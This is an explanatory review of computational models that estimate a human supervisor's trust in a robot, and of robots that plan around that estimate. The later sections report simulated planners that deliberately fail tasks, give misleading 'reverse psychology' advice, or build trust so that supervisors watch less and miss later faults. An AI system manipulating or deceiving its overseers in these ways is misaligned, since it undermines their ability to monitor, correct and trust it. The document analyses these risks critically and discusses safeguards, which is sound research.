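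In 2015 Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek presented OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, which also uses the supervisor's behaviour. It treats trust as a number from 0 to 1, divides that range into 300 steps and assigns a probability to each. These probabilities show how uncertain the robot's estimate is. They can also peak at two different levels of trust, for example when the robot keeps failing but its supervisor keeps reporting that her trust has grown.

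In the version that Xu describes in most detail, the model updates every three seconds, using five kinds of evidence:

- p, the robot's performance, based on how often its software fails to produce a command (1 is good and 0 is bad)
- i, whether the supervisor took over
- e, whether she had another reason to take over, such as a new route to follow
- c, a button press reporting that trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same, if she made one
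- f, a trust rating, if she gave one

The first step is to predict trust from performance. If t is trust and k numbers the three-second periods, the expected value is

t(k − 1) + ω_b + ω_p · p(k) + ω_d · [p(k) − p(k − 1)]

The three ω values differ from person to person. For one participant, ω_b was −0.0089, ω_p was 0.0153 and ω_d was 0.0029. While the robot works well, this person's trust rises by 0.0064 every three seconds. It drops by 0.0118 in the first three seconds of a failure and by 0.0089 in each three seconds after that. A 30-second failure lowers trust by about 0.09, and the robot must then work well for about 42 seconds to restore it. Actual trust may differ from the expected value, so the model assigns some probability to nearby values.

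The second step is to correct the prediction using what the supervisor did. For the same participant, the probability of a takeover in a given period is S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where

x = 131.2 − 157.1·t − 9,887·Δt + 83.84·e

and Δt is the latest change in trust. If trust is steady and there is no other reason to intervene, the probability is 99.6% when trust is 0.80 and 0.4% when it is 0.87. Suppose the robot considers these two values equally likely, and then the supervisor takes over. It should now give 0.80 a probability of 99.6%. But if she has just received a new route, both values predict a takeover, so the robot learns nothing about her trust. This is a partial answer to the problem that people take over for many reasons, although someone has to tell the software what those reasons are.

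The weight on Δt is also large. According to the formula, this person would almost certainly take over after trust dropped by just 0.004, even from full trust. While trust was rising normally, they would be likely to take over only if it was below about 0.43. When Xu tested the model on later sessions with this participant, it was right about 72% of the time as to whether they were intervening. Some of the errors come from uncertainty about trust, but the weights probably still exaggerate how sharply behaviour depends on it.

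Button presses and ratings correct the estimate in the same way. A "trust lost" press makes trust values below the previous one more likely, with some allowance for pressing the wrong button. A rating moves the estimate only part of the way towards the number given, because people are imprecise about their own trust.

### Fitting OPTIMo to one person

Xu fitted a separate model to each of 21 robotics researchers, who supervised a simulated drone as it followed roads, forest paths and coastlines. Each person did ten short sessions and rated their trust after each one. They also pressed a trust button every 5 to 10 seconds.

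The software fitted the model to the first five sessions. Starting from random weights, it worked out the most plausible history of the person's trust, using both earlier and later events. It then adjusted the weights to fit that history better, and repeated both steps until the weights settled. For the other five sessions, the model predicted the ratings using only past events, as it would during a real task. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, which penalise large misses more heavily, on a scale from 0 to 1.

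| Model | Fitted to | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| OPTIMo, updated every 3 seconds | Each person | 0.16 |
| OPTIMo, updated once per session | Each person | 0.12 |
| 1992 model, software failures only | Each person | 0.32 |
| 1992 model, plus whether the drone lost sight of its route | Each person | 0.27 |
| 1992 model, plus whether the drone lost sight of its route | Everyone together | 0.14 |

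The 1992 model seems to have done badly as a personal model because five ratings are too few to set its weights. When trained on data from all 21 people, it performed almost as well as OPTIMo. However, it then needed data on when the drone had lost its route, and a robot usually can't detect this during a real flight.

OPTIMo had its own advantage because it could use takeovers and button presses during the test sessions. The comparison therefore shows that this evidence is useful, but not that OPTIMo's equation for how performance changes trust is better. Xu also chose some general settings because they gave the best predictions on the same data, so the errors would probably be somewhat larger for new people.

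### Why trust settles: the Beta model

In OPTIMo, three seconds of good work raise trust by the same amount however long the supervisor has known the robot. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming*, wanted a model in which trust settles with experience, as it does in most people. They used the Beta distribution, which describes an uncertain number between 0 and 1 by means of two positive quantities, α and β. Expected trust is

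α / (α + β)

Each success adds a weight w_s to α, and each failure adds a weight w_f to β. One of Guo and Yang's illustrations starts with α = 60 and β = 40 and uses w_s = 20 and w_f = 50. Suppose these values describe a supervisor whose robot succeeds 80% of the time.

| Event | α | β | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Success | 80 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Failure | 80 | 90 | 0.47 |
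| Success | 100 | 90 | 0.53 |
| Success | 120 | 90 | 0.57 |
| After 50 tasks, 40 of them successful | 860 | 540 | 0.61 |
| Another failure | 860 | 590 | 0.59 |

The early failure lowers trust by 20 points, and the robot would need five successes in a row to undo it. The same failure after 50 tasks lowers trust by only 2 points, because α and β have grown so large that one more result hardly changes their ratio.

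Failures can have a smaller effect than successes even when they are given a larger weight. If α is 10 and β is 90, trust is 0.10. A failure would lower it by only 0.03, while a success would raise it by 0.15, because a supervisor who already expects the robot to fail learns little from another failure.

If the robot's reliability r stays constant, trust eventually settles at

r · w_s / [r · w_s + (1 − r) · w_f]

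In the example, trust settles at 16/26, or about 0.62, although the robot succeeds 80% of the time. It would settle at 0.80 only if successes and failures had equal weight. So if trust is the supervisor's estimate of the robot's chance of success, the model implies that someone who gives failures more weight will keep undertrusting the robot however long they work with it. Guo and Yang found that their participants generally gave failures more weight. However, they fitted the model to trust ratings, which aren't necessarily estimates of the robot's chance of success.

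### Predicting trust in four drones

Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people, who steered four simulated drones and checked their images for threats. The drones also reported threats, with reliability set at 70%, 80% or 90%. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

To predict one person's ratings, the model first learned typical starting values and weights from the other 38 people. It then adjusted both using the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. This is a sensible compromise between a personal model and a pooled one, because the estimates for a new supervisor start from typical values and become more specific to her as she gives more ratings.

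The Beta model's average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for the 1992 model and 0.139 for OPTIMo. But Guo and Yang gave all three models only the robot's record of successes and failures, so OPTIMo lacked the data on takeovers that it was designed to use. The result supports the Beta model's account of how performance changes trust, but it doesn't show which model would do best with all the evidence a real robot could collect.

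More frequent ratings helped more than a longer training period:

| Ratings after the first ten trials | Average error |
|---|---|
| Every 2 trials | 0.059 |
| Every 5 trials | 0.064 |
| Every 10 trials | 0.072 |
| Every 25 trials | 0.085 |

By comparison, extending the initial period from 10 trials to 40 reduced the error only from 0.072 to 0.068. A robot could therefore start work after a short introduction, as long as it kept asking for ratings occasionally. Guo and Yang did not include in their comparison the simple approach of assuming that trust had not changed since the last rating. That approach might be hard to beat, since most participants' trust settled.

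The model also did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang identified "oscillators", whose trust ratings kept swinging, and "disbelievers", four participants who almost always reported very low trust. A robot's string of successes is poor evidence that a disbeliever's trust has risen.

The model is also limited by its assumption that a robot's reliability is constant. Suppose engineers fix the robot in the example after its 50th task, and it never fails again. The model would need 65 consecutive successes to raise its estimate from 0.61 to 0.80. A supervisor who knew about the repair might change her mind much sooner.

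### Updating before the task ends

The Beta model also updates its trust estimate only after each task ends, although a supervisor watching an arm drift towards an obstacle may lose trust long before the arm hits anything. In *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024) update the estimate at every step of a task. Their robot arm carried a tile past an obstacle in 20 steps.

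A person first demonstrated the job by moving the arm by hand. From these demonstrations, software learned to score each of the robot's movements from −1 to 1. A score above a threshold adds to α in proportion to the score, and a lower score adds to β. The model also gives older evidence less weight, which should help when a robot's reliability changes.

The estimates changed in plausible ways. In one successful run, estimated trust fell from 16% to below 10% halfway through, then rose to 21% by the end. In another, it fell while the arm approached the obstacle too quickly. The fitted weights were 3.79 for good movements and 4.54 for bad ones, so bad movements again counted for more.

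Dagdanov and colleagues compared this model, which updates at every step, with their own version of Guo and Yang's simpler model, which updates once per task. Over five test runs, the average error at the end of a run was about 5 percentage points for the new model and 12 for the simpler one. The simpler model was closer in the first two runs, which were successful, and the new model was closer in the other three.

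This evidence is very limited because all the data came from one 25-year-old man with technical experience. He rated his trust only at the end of each run, not during it, so nobody knows whether it really dipped and recovered.

### Inferring trust from choices

Giving ratings is a burden for the supervisor, so researchers have looked for other training data. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) describes a model trained on people's preferences between pairs of robot movements in a shared chemistry task. Once trained, the model predicts those preferences from the behaviour of the person and the robot, without asking the person more questions. But it relies partly on body language, which a remote robot usually cannot observe.

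Mangalindan and colleagues trained their model of the hospital deliveries using only data that a remote robot could easily record: whether people sent the robot or steered it, what happened, and which message followed a failure. In this input-output hidden Markov model, the probability of moving between high and low trust depends only on the current state and the latest events, which are the inputs. The output is the person's choice, and the trust state determines how likely each choice is.

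The estimate changes twice per delivery. At the start of the experiment, the probability of high trust is 0.06. Suppose a participant sends the robot to a single room. People with high trust always do this, according to the fitted model, and people with low trust do it 51% of the time. Her choice is therefore weak evidence of high trust, and Bayes' rule gives

0.06 × 1.00 / (0.06 × 1.00 + 0.94 × 0.51) = 0.11

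The robot then succeeds. High trust stays high after a success, and low trust becomes high with probability 0.21, so the new value is

0.11 × 1.00 + 0.89 × 0.21 = 0.30

The estimated probability rises from 0.06 to 0.11 because the robot has learned something about her trust, which hasn't changed. It then rises to 0.30 because the robot predicts that her trust itself may have changed. If she keeps sending the robot to single rooms and it keeps succeeding, the probability reaches 0.90 after four deliveries.

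A stranger result occurs when the first delivery fails and the robot gives a long explanation. The published values then imply that the probability of high trust rises from 0.11 to 0.17, because they include a 10% chance that low trust becomes high after such a message. That 10% was estimated from only a few recoveries, so the increase may be accidental.

A single choice can also affect the estimate too much. If people with high trust always send the robot to single rooms, then anyone who steers there even once must have low trust, whatever the robot did before. But an operator might steer only because she wants a break from counting medicine. The published probability of 1.00 is presumably rounded, but a practical system should make more allowance for choices unrelated to trust.

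### Two levels or a continuous scale

A probability of 0.30 means that there is a 30% chance that the supervisor's trust is high, not that her trust is 30% of the maximum. She might be quite sure that the robot deserves a moderate amount of trust, but a model with only two levels of trust cannot represent this.

Two levels of trust are easier to learn from little data, and they may be enough to predict whether the supervisor will send the robot. They are less useful for measuring calibration, because the robot can't compare "high" with its own success rate. OPTIMo and the Beta model use a continuous scale, although its meaning depends on the ratings used to fit them.

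### Personal or pooled models

Mangalindan and colleagues pooled the choices of 16 people, so their model would produce the same trust estimate from the same sequence of events for everyone. That is a problem if one person steers because she distrusts the robot and another because he likes driving. Fitting a separate model to each person avoids this but leaves little data for each model, as the 1992 model's poor results in Xu's comparison suggest.

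In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) had 51 people supervise a simulated group of robots searching for survivors and choose how widely the group spread out. Participants could report at any time that their trust had risen or fallen by five percentage points, and the simulation paused for a report if 45 seconds passed without one. Their model weights good and bad performance separately, so trust can fall faster than it rises, or the reverse.

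They then sorted people into three groups by how slowly their trust changed:

- 59% were "ambivalent", with broadly similar responses to good and bad performance.
- 33% were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to regain it.
- 8% were "optimistic", quick to gain trust and slow to lose it.

These percentages correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, or 49 in total, so the grouping apparently left out two participants. If the pattern holds more widely, the saying that trust is easy to lose and hard to regain applies to only a minority of people.

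Williams and colleagues fitted the models to one session and tested them on the next. The group models for pessimists and optimists had smaller maximum errors than the personal models. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, which is plausible because a personal model can fit chance variation in one session that won't recur in the next. But the comparison seems to favour small groups because it uses the largest error in each group, and the largest error among four optimists will usually be smaller than the largest among 49 people.

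The groups would also be useful only if a robot could quickly tell which one a new supervisor belonged to. Williams and colleagues suggest that this may be easier than fitting a complete personal model, but they did not test it. They assigned each person to a group using a personal model they had already fitted.

It is hard to say which approach predicts best. Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette (2020), in *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that researchers have built most trust models for one kind of robot or task, with no common scale for judging accuracy. For example, OPTIMo's error was 0.12 and the Beta model's was 0.07, but the difference may reflect the tasks more than the models. In Xu's study of OPTIMo, participants gave one trust rating per session and had to take over when the drone went astray. In Guo and Yang's study of the Beta model, participants gave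 a rating after every trial and received a new threat report each time.

### Trust, or a tendency to rely?

When researchers fit a model only to people's choices, they estimate the hidden quantity that best explains those choices and choose to call it trust. In the hospital model, a person with "high trust" always sends the robot on simple deliveries and nearly always on harder ones. A person who is impatient, tired or bad at steering could just as well make the same choices.

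Gao and Lee's model has separate variables for trust, self-confidence, the preference for automation, and the supervisor's belief about how capable the automation is, which gradually changes her trust. The hospital model represents all four with a single hidden state. If a worker became better at steering and so steered more often, its estimate of her trust in the robot would fall, although only her self-confidence had changed.

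This objection applies less to OPTIMo, because its estimates have to fit ratings and button presses as well as takeovers. The Beta model avoids the objection by predicting only ratings, but it therefore can't predict when a supervisor will take over.

Mangalindan and colleagues have good evidence that the hidden state in their model is related to trust, because the model's estimates agree with what people said. After each delivery, participants rated their trust from 1 to 10, which the model did not use. The researchers averaged the ratings and the estimates over sets of three deliveries and fitted a curve relating the two. On this curve, an average rating of 3 corresponds to a 16% probability of high trust, a rating of 5 to 50%, and a rating of 7 to 82%.

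The agreement is weaker evidence than the smooth curve suggests. The curve shows the median estimate at each level of rating, so it doesn't show how much individual estimates varied. The comparison also left out one participant, who gave the same rating every time. And both the estimates and the ratings should rise when the robot succeeds, so they would tend to agree even if the model were tracking willingness to use the robot rather than trust.

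A better test would change something that affects reliance but not trust. For example, researchers could make steering slower halfway through the experiment while keeping the robot's success rate the same. People would probably send the robot more often, even though they had no new reason to trust it. If the estimate rose while the ratings stayed level, the model would be measuring reliance. In the hospital experiment, the reward for steering was always 30 points, so its data cannot separate reliance from trust.

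## What happens when a robot plans around its supervisor's trust?

If a robot arm reaches for an object that its supervisor doesn't trust it to handle, she will probably take over, and the attempt is wasted. A robot with an estimate of her trust could instead ask for help, slow down, or start with an easier object. The estimate also lets the robot influence how closely she watches it, which is not always in her interest.

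A common way to build such a robot is with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is trust. The robot repeats five steps:

1. It estimates how likely each level of trust is.
2. For each available action, it predicts how the supervisor will respond, what result will follow and how her trust will change.
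3. It chooses the action with the best expected result over the long run.
4. It observes what the supervisor does and whether the task succeeds.
5. It updates its estimate of trust and starts again.

The third step amounts to finding the action a that gives the largest value of

R(b, a) + γ · V(b′)

Here b is the current estimate of trust and R is the expected score for the next task. V(b′) is the score the robot can expect from all later tasks, given b′, its estimate of trust by then. γ is slightly below 1, so later points count a little less. A robot that plans this way may choose an action that scores fewer points now if it improves trust enough to earn more later.

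### An arm that asks for help

Mangalindan and colleagues used this method to decide whether their grocery robot should try to collect an object or ask for help. Supervisors watched the simulated arm through several camera views.

Their first experiment measured how people respond. They recruited 39 students and excluded six for reasons such as constantly checking their phones. Each of the other 33 supervised the robot at 41 clear shelves and 30 obstructed ones. The robot asked for help at random, with a probability of 10% at clear shelves and 33% at obstructed ones.

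The researchers then fitted a model with two levels of trust. At clear shelves, people let the robot try at least 97% of the time, whatever their trust. At obstructed shelves, they did so 94% of the time when trust was high and 43% when it was low. The model gave these probabilities for what happened to trust at an obstructed shelf:

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
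| Robot succeeded | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Robot failed, or supervisor interrupted | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Robot asked for help | 1.00 | 0.13 |

Successes at clear shelves did not restore low trust, perhaps because they showed little about harder jobs.

The best policy under this model never asks for help at a clear shelf. At an obstructed shelf, it asks unless the probability of high trust is above about 0.73. That probability starts at 0.82. Suppose the robot comes to six obstructed shelves in a row and the supervisor interrupts it at the first:

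| Shelf | Probability of high trust | Robot's action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | Tries, but the supervisor interrupts |
| 2 | 0.57 | Asks for help |
| 3 | 0.63 | Asks for help |
| 4 | 0.68 | Asks for help |
| 5 | 0.72 | Asks for help |
| 6 | 0.75 | Tries again |

This POMDP barely sacrifices points now for more points later, although POMDPs can do so. Under the grocery scores, the robot should ask at an obstructed shelf unless the supervisor is more than 80% likely to let it try, which happens when the probability of high trust is above 0.73. A robot that considered only the next shelf would follow the same rule.

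Asking for help may not build trust, since the estimate of 0.13 has an uncertainty of 0.17 and the true effect could be zero. If it is zero, the robot in the table would start trying again while its supervisor's trust was still low. By the same estimates, trying would restore low trust about 21% of the time, which is more often than asking would. The supervisor would allow 43% of attempts, 75% of those would succeed, and 64% of the successes would restore trust.

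In the second experiment, 18 of the 20 people recruited provided usable data. Each supervised 40 shelves with the trust-aware robot and 40 with a robot that ignored trust and never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). People also interrupted the trust-aware robot less and rated their trust in it higher afterwards (50.7 compared with 44.9).

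The trust-aware robot probably helped, but the gap between its score and that of the robot that ignored trust is larger than the payoffs would predict. With the interruption rates from the first experiment, a robot that never asks should average about 76 points over 40 shelves. No policy should average more than about 81, unless supervisors can tell which attempts will fail. More frequent interruptions of the robot that ignored trust could explain part of the gap, and luck in when the robots failed could explain some of the rest.

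The comparison also can't show that estimating trust caused the benefit. The other robot never asked for help, so the benefit may have come from asking at some obstructed shelves, regardless of how much the supervisor trusted the robot. A better comparison would be a robot that asked equally often but at random.

### When the supervisor has another job

A remote supervisor often has other work, and a request for help interrupts it. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), people supervising the grocery robot also had to keep a cursor inside a moving ball for a total of five seconds. If they did this quickly enough, they earned 0.25 or 0.5 points, depending on the ball's speed.

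Eleven people provided data for the model. Their trust averaged 7.4 on an 11-point scale after the robot succeeded, 7.0 after it asked for help, 6.6 after it failed and 6.2 after they interrupted it. In the model, trust equals 0.92 times its previous value plus an amount that depends on what just happened. For a request for help at an obstructed shelf, that amount was 0.52.

They interpret the positive number as a sign that asking increases trust, but it does so only when trust is below 6.5. If trust is 5, a request raises it to 0.92 × 5 + 0.52, or 5.12. If trust is 7, a request lowers it to 6.96. Of the four average ratings, only the one after an interruption was below 6.5.

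The model also includes engagement, a score from 0 to 10 for how absorbed the supervisor is in the second task. At an obstructed shelf, the probability that the supervisor lets the robot try is S(0.20 · trust + 0.40 · engagement − 2.7), where S is the same S-shaped function as in OPTIMo. With trust at 7, this probability is 67% when engagement is 5 and 91% when it is 9. A robot that inferred trust from reliance alone would therefore overestimate the trust of a supervisor who was absorbed in the second task.

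This robot used model predictive control rather than a POMDP. It planned five shelves ahead using the expected values of trust and engagement, carried out the first action, then planned again. At obstructed shelves, it always asked for help when engagement was below 5. Otherwise, it asked for help when trust was below a threshold, which was lower for people who were doing well at the second task.

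Five people tested the robot and compared it with one that never asked. The median score was 65.75 with the planner and 57 without it, and together they interrupted the robot 16 times with the planner and 23 without. Five people are too few to show a reliable benefit. The drop in interruptions is also partly automatic, because nobody can interrupt an attempt that the robot doesn't make.

### Slowing down when trust falls

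Xu designed a simpler robot that reacts to a loss of trust but does not plan ahead. Its controller, called Trust-Aware Conservative Control, compares OPTIMo's latest estimate of trust with those from the previous 15 seconds. It subtracts the highest recent value from the latest if trust is falling, or the lowest if trust is rising.

Suppose estimated trust has fallen from 0.80 to 0.72 in the past ten seconds, a shift of −0.08. If this supervisor's threshold is −0.05, the robot becomes more cautious until trust has risen enough to cross a second threshold. Xu set both thresholds for each person, based on how much their trust fell when they took over in training and how much it rose before they next reported a gain.

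A cautious robot slows down and smooths its steering by making each command a weighted average of the previous command and the one the software has just calculated. In the mild version, the robot slowed to 80% of normal speed and took about half a second to complete 63% of a sudden turn. In the strong version, it slowed to 60% and took a second to turn as far. Xu intended the hesitation to prompt the supervisor to help, and the smoothing to reduce jerky movements caused by blurred images.

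Forty-six people, most of them robotics students, supervised a simulated drone with the mild version of trust-aware control, the strong version, and none. On average, both versions covered more of the route than the ordinary drone and needed fewer takeovers. People trusted the mild version most and the strong version least, and many found it frustratingly slow. None of these individual measures differed significantly between the drones.

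Xu then ranked the three drones for each person. The mild version ranked best for trust and perceived collaboration, and the differences between the drones were significant (p = 0.003). It also ranked best for performance and workload, but those differences were not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.061). The evidence that people liked the mild version is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helped them do the job.

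Twelve of the participants later sat in a research vehicle while it drove around a one-kilometre gravel track at the Canadian Space Agency. With the mild controller, they finished faster on average and trusted the vehicle more, but neither difference was significant. They took over about as often with the controller as without it. The trust models came from the drone sessions and were less accurate for the vehicle, with an average error of 0.21 compared with 0.14 for the drone.

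### Starting with the easy objects

A robot can also avoid interruptions by changing the order of its work. In the table-clearing study in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a robot had to remove three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. For each object, the person could let the robot pick it up or step in and do it themselves. Stepping in scored 0.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails |
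|---|---|---|
| Bottle | +1 | 0 |
| Can of fish | +2 | −4 |
| Wine glass | +3 | −9 |

The researchers fitted their model to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot and reported their trust after each object. People stepped in most often for the glass, especially when their trust was low. Adding trust to the model only slightly improved its predictions of people's choices.

Using the resulting POMDP, the robot moved the bottles first, while trust was still low, and the glass last. A robot that ignored trust started with the glass because it was worth the most. In online tests with 201 people, the trust-aware robot scored significantly more. People were 54% less likely to step in for the can and 31% less likely to step in for the glass. In a laboratory test with a real robot and 20 people, nobody in the trust-aware group stepped in for the can, and people stepped in for the glass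 71% less often.

Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Both robots always succeeded, so both gained trust as they worked, but the trust-aware one had gained some before it reached for the glass. A robot that always moved bottles first might have done just as well, so the experiments support starting with easy objects more clearly than they support estimating each person's trust.

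### Earning less supervision

Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, modelled a supervisor who watches less as her trust grows. Their robot chooses between the route she expects and a more efficient one that looks wrong to her because her map is inaccurate. If she sees it take the efficient route, she will probably stop it and trust it less. If she isn't watching and it reaches its goal, she trusts it more.

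The model has four levels of trust. Taking the expected route always raises trust by one level, up to the maximum. Taking the efficient route lowers trust with probability ω, the probability that the supervisor is watching, and otherwise raises it. The researchers used participants' choices in their experiment to estimate ω at 0.72, 0.64, 0.52 and 0.23, from the lowest level of trust to the highest. Under the best policy, the robot takes the expected route at the two lower levels and the efficient route at the two higher ones.

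The experiment had 79 participants. In each of ten rounds, a participant could watch the robot or earn 100 points by labelling images. The trust-aware robot was much more efficient than one that always took the expected route. By the last round, participants' average trust in the trust-aware robot was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for a robot that chose its route at random and 0.39 for one that always took the efficient route.

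The researchers' choice of costs explains much of the saving. In the task for the highest level of trust, the expected route cost 500 units and the efficient one cost 19. In the other three tasks, the expected route cost only 2 to 9 units more than the efficient one. The robot also did not have to infer each person's trust, because it got this from a questionnaire after every round.

The analysis left out people who watched the robot in three or fewer rounds, because they had seen too little of its behaviour. This seems reasonable, but it may have removed people who quickly came to trust the robot, and the model is supposed to explain their behaviour.

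Watching less was sensible in this game. Success earned 100 points, stopping a failing robot earned 50, and an unwatched failure lost 200. A participant who could spot every failure should have watched only if the robot was more than 40% likely to fail. If an unwatched failure had lost 2,000 points, that threshold would have been about 5%. A supervisor in the model would watch equally often in both cases, because her monitoring depends only on her trust.

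The robot also had no reason to keep the supervisor watching, because it planned as if its map were correct. If the map were wrong, a supervisor at the lowest level of trust would be watching during 72% of the robot's mistakes, compared with only 23% for one at the highest level. A robot that makes a good impression while people are watching closely could therefore make them less likely to notice a fault later.

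### When planning becomes manipulation

A planner chooses actions that improve its score, and some of those actions mislead the supervisor. The table-clearing researchers found an example when they simulated a robot that was 90% likely to drop the wine glass and so needed the person to step in. With no way to lower the person's trust, the robot reached for the glass first, when people were most likely to stop it.

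The researchers then allowed the robot to fail on purpose and reduced the reward for a bottle to 0.3 points. The new plan began with the can, to test how much the person trusted the robot. If the person let it continue, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would stop it from taking the glass.

The robot can gain by failing deliberately because letting it try the glass loses 7.8 points on average, while failing with all three bottles gives up only 0.9. This is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to step in. In 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one designed to maximise trust.

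One can defend the plan because it protects the glass and gives the person a more accurate idea of the robot's chances of handling it safely. But it also misleads them about the robot's chances with bottles. The plan depends on the model's assumption that people don't expect the robot to deceive them. Someone who knew that the robot sometimes failed on purpose would have less reason to step in for the glass after a failure with a bottle.

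Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that gives misleading advice. The robot scouts 15 sites and tells a person whether to wear protective gear. The person follows its advice with a probability equal to their trust. The planner models a person who doesn't follow the advice either as using their own judgement or as doing the opposite, which is the reverse psychology of the title.

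Suppose a person's trust in the robot is 0.2, and they do the opposite of what it recommends 80% of the time. If the robot detects a threat, the best way to get them into protective gear is to say they don't need it. This advice turns out to be wrong, so their trust falls further and their next response becomes easier to predict. When trust is already low, the planner therefore has an incentive to keep it low.

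Guo and colleagues also tested a planner that received a bonus whenever it gained trust. The bonus was worth about 30 points at the first site and almost nothing at the last. The table shows average results over 10,000 simulated missions with an accurate robot and a starting trust of 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

| What the planner assumes and values | Score if the person does the opposite | Score if the person uses their own judgement | Final trust |
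|---|---|---|---|
| Person does the opposite; mission score only | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Person does the opposite; bonus for gaining trust | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Person uses their own judgement; mission score only | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

Misleading advice works only if people do the opposite of what the robot recommends. If they use their own judgement, the planner that expects the opposite scores about 100 points worse than the one with the correct assumption. The paper cites evidence that people sometimes use reverse psychology with one another, but none that supervisors respond to robots this way. The result is best read as a warning about planning with an untested model of the supervisor.

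A robot can influence its supervisor without giving false information. Xu noticed that several participants kept taking over even when the robot was doing very well, and suggests persuading such people to give it a fair chance. One suggested technique, asymmetric dominance, adds an inferior option to make another look more attractive. This might correct undertrust if the robot is as good as its software estimates, but it would discourage a supervisor from making a justified takeover if the software is overconfident.

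### Rewards, disclosure and limits on actions

Adding a bonus for gaining trust to the planner's reward can reduce manipulation. With this bonus, the simulated scout gave honest advice in most situations, although it could still mislead people near the end of the mission or when trust started very low. The bonus worked because the scout gained trust only by being right. If it could also gain trust by denying responsibility for its failures, the bonus would reward those denials too.

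A reward for calibration would be a better match for what the supervisor needs. For example, a designer could subtract

c · (t − r)²

from the score, where t is the supervisor's estimate of the robot's chance of success, r is the actual chance, and c sets how much the error matters. None of the planners described here used such a reward. It would also have to cover each task separately. With a single number for trust, a robot could earn the reward by failing with bottles until people had the right expectations about the glass.

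Zahedi and colleagues propose a different change for robots whose map might be wrong. The planner would assume a small chance that the robot fails while nobody is watching, and assign that failure a large penalty and a rapid loss of trust. This would reduce the benefit of building complete trust. They did not include this safeguard in their experiment.

Another possible safeguard is to tell supervisors how the robot uses their trust. Participants in Xu's drone study knew that some of the drones would react to changes in their trust, but not which ones. The study can't show what difference this information made, because everyone received it. Disclosure should have little effect on how well a robot can influence trust by asking for help or slowing down, because both actions still make sense to a supervisor who knows the reason for them. A robot that fails on purpose would lose much of its influence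 if its supervisor knew the failures were deliberate.

Designers can also limit which actions the planner may choose. The simulated table-clearing robot failed on purpose only after the researchers gave it that option. They also changed the reward for bottles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the option, and no people took part. The grocery robot is a better example because people did test it. It could only attempt the task or ask for help, and neither action gave false information about its abilities.

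Letting a robot warn people honestly may work as well as removing its option to deceive them. The researchers explain that the table-clearing arm failed on purpose because it could not speak. If it could warn people that it would probably drop the glass, and they stepped in, it could move the bottles properly and keep the 0.9 points, so it would have no reason to fail deliberately.
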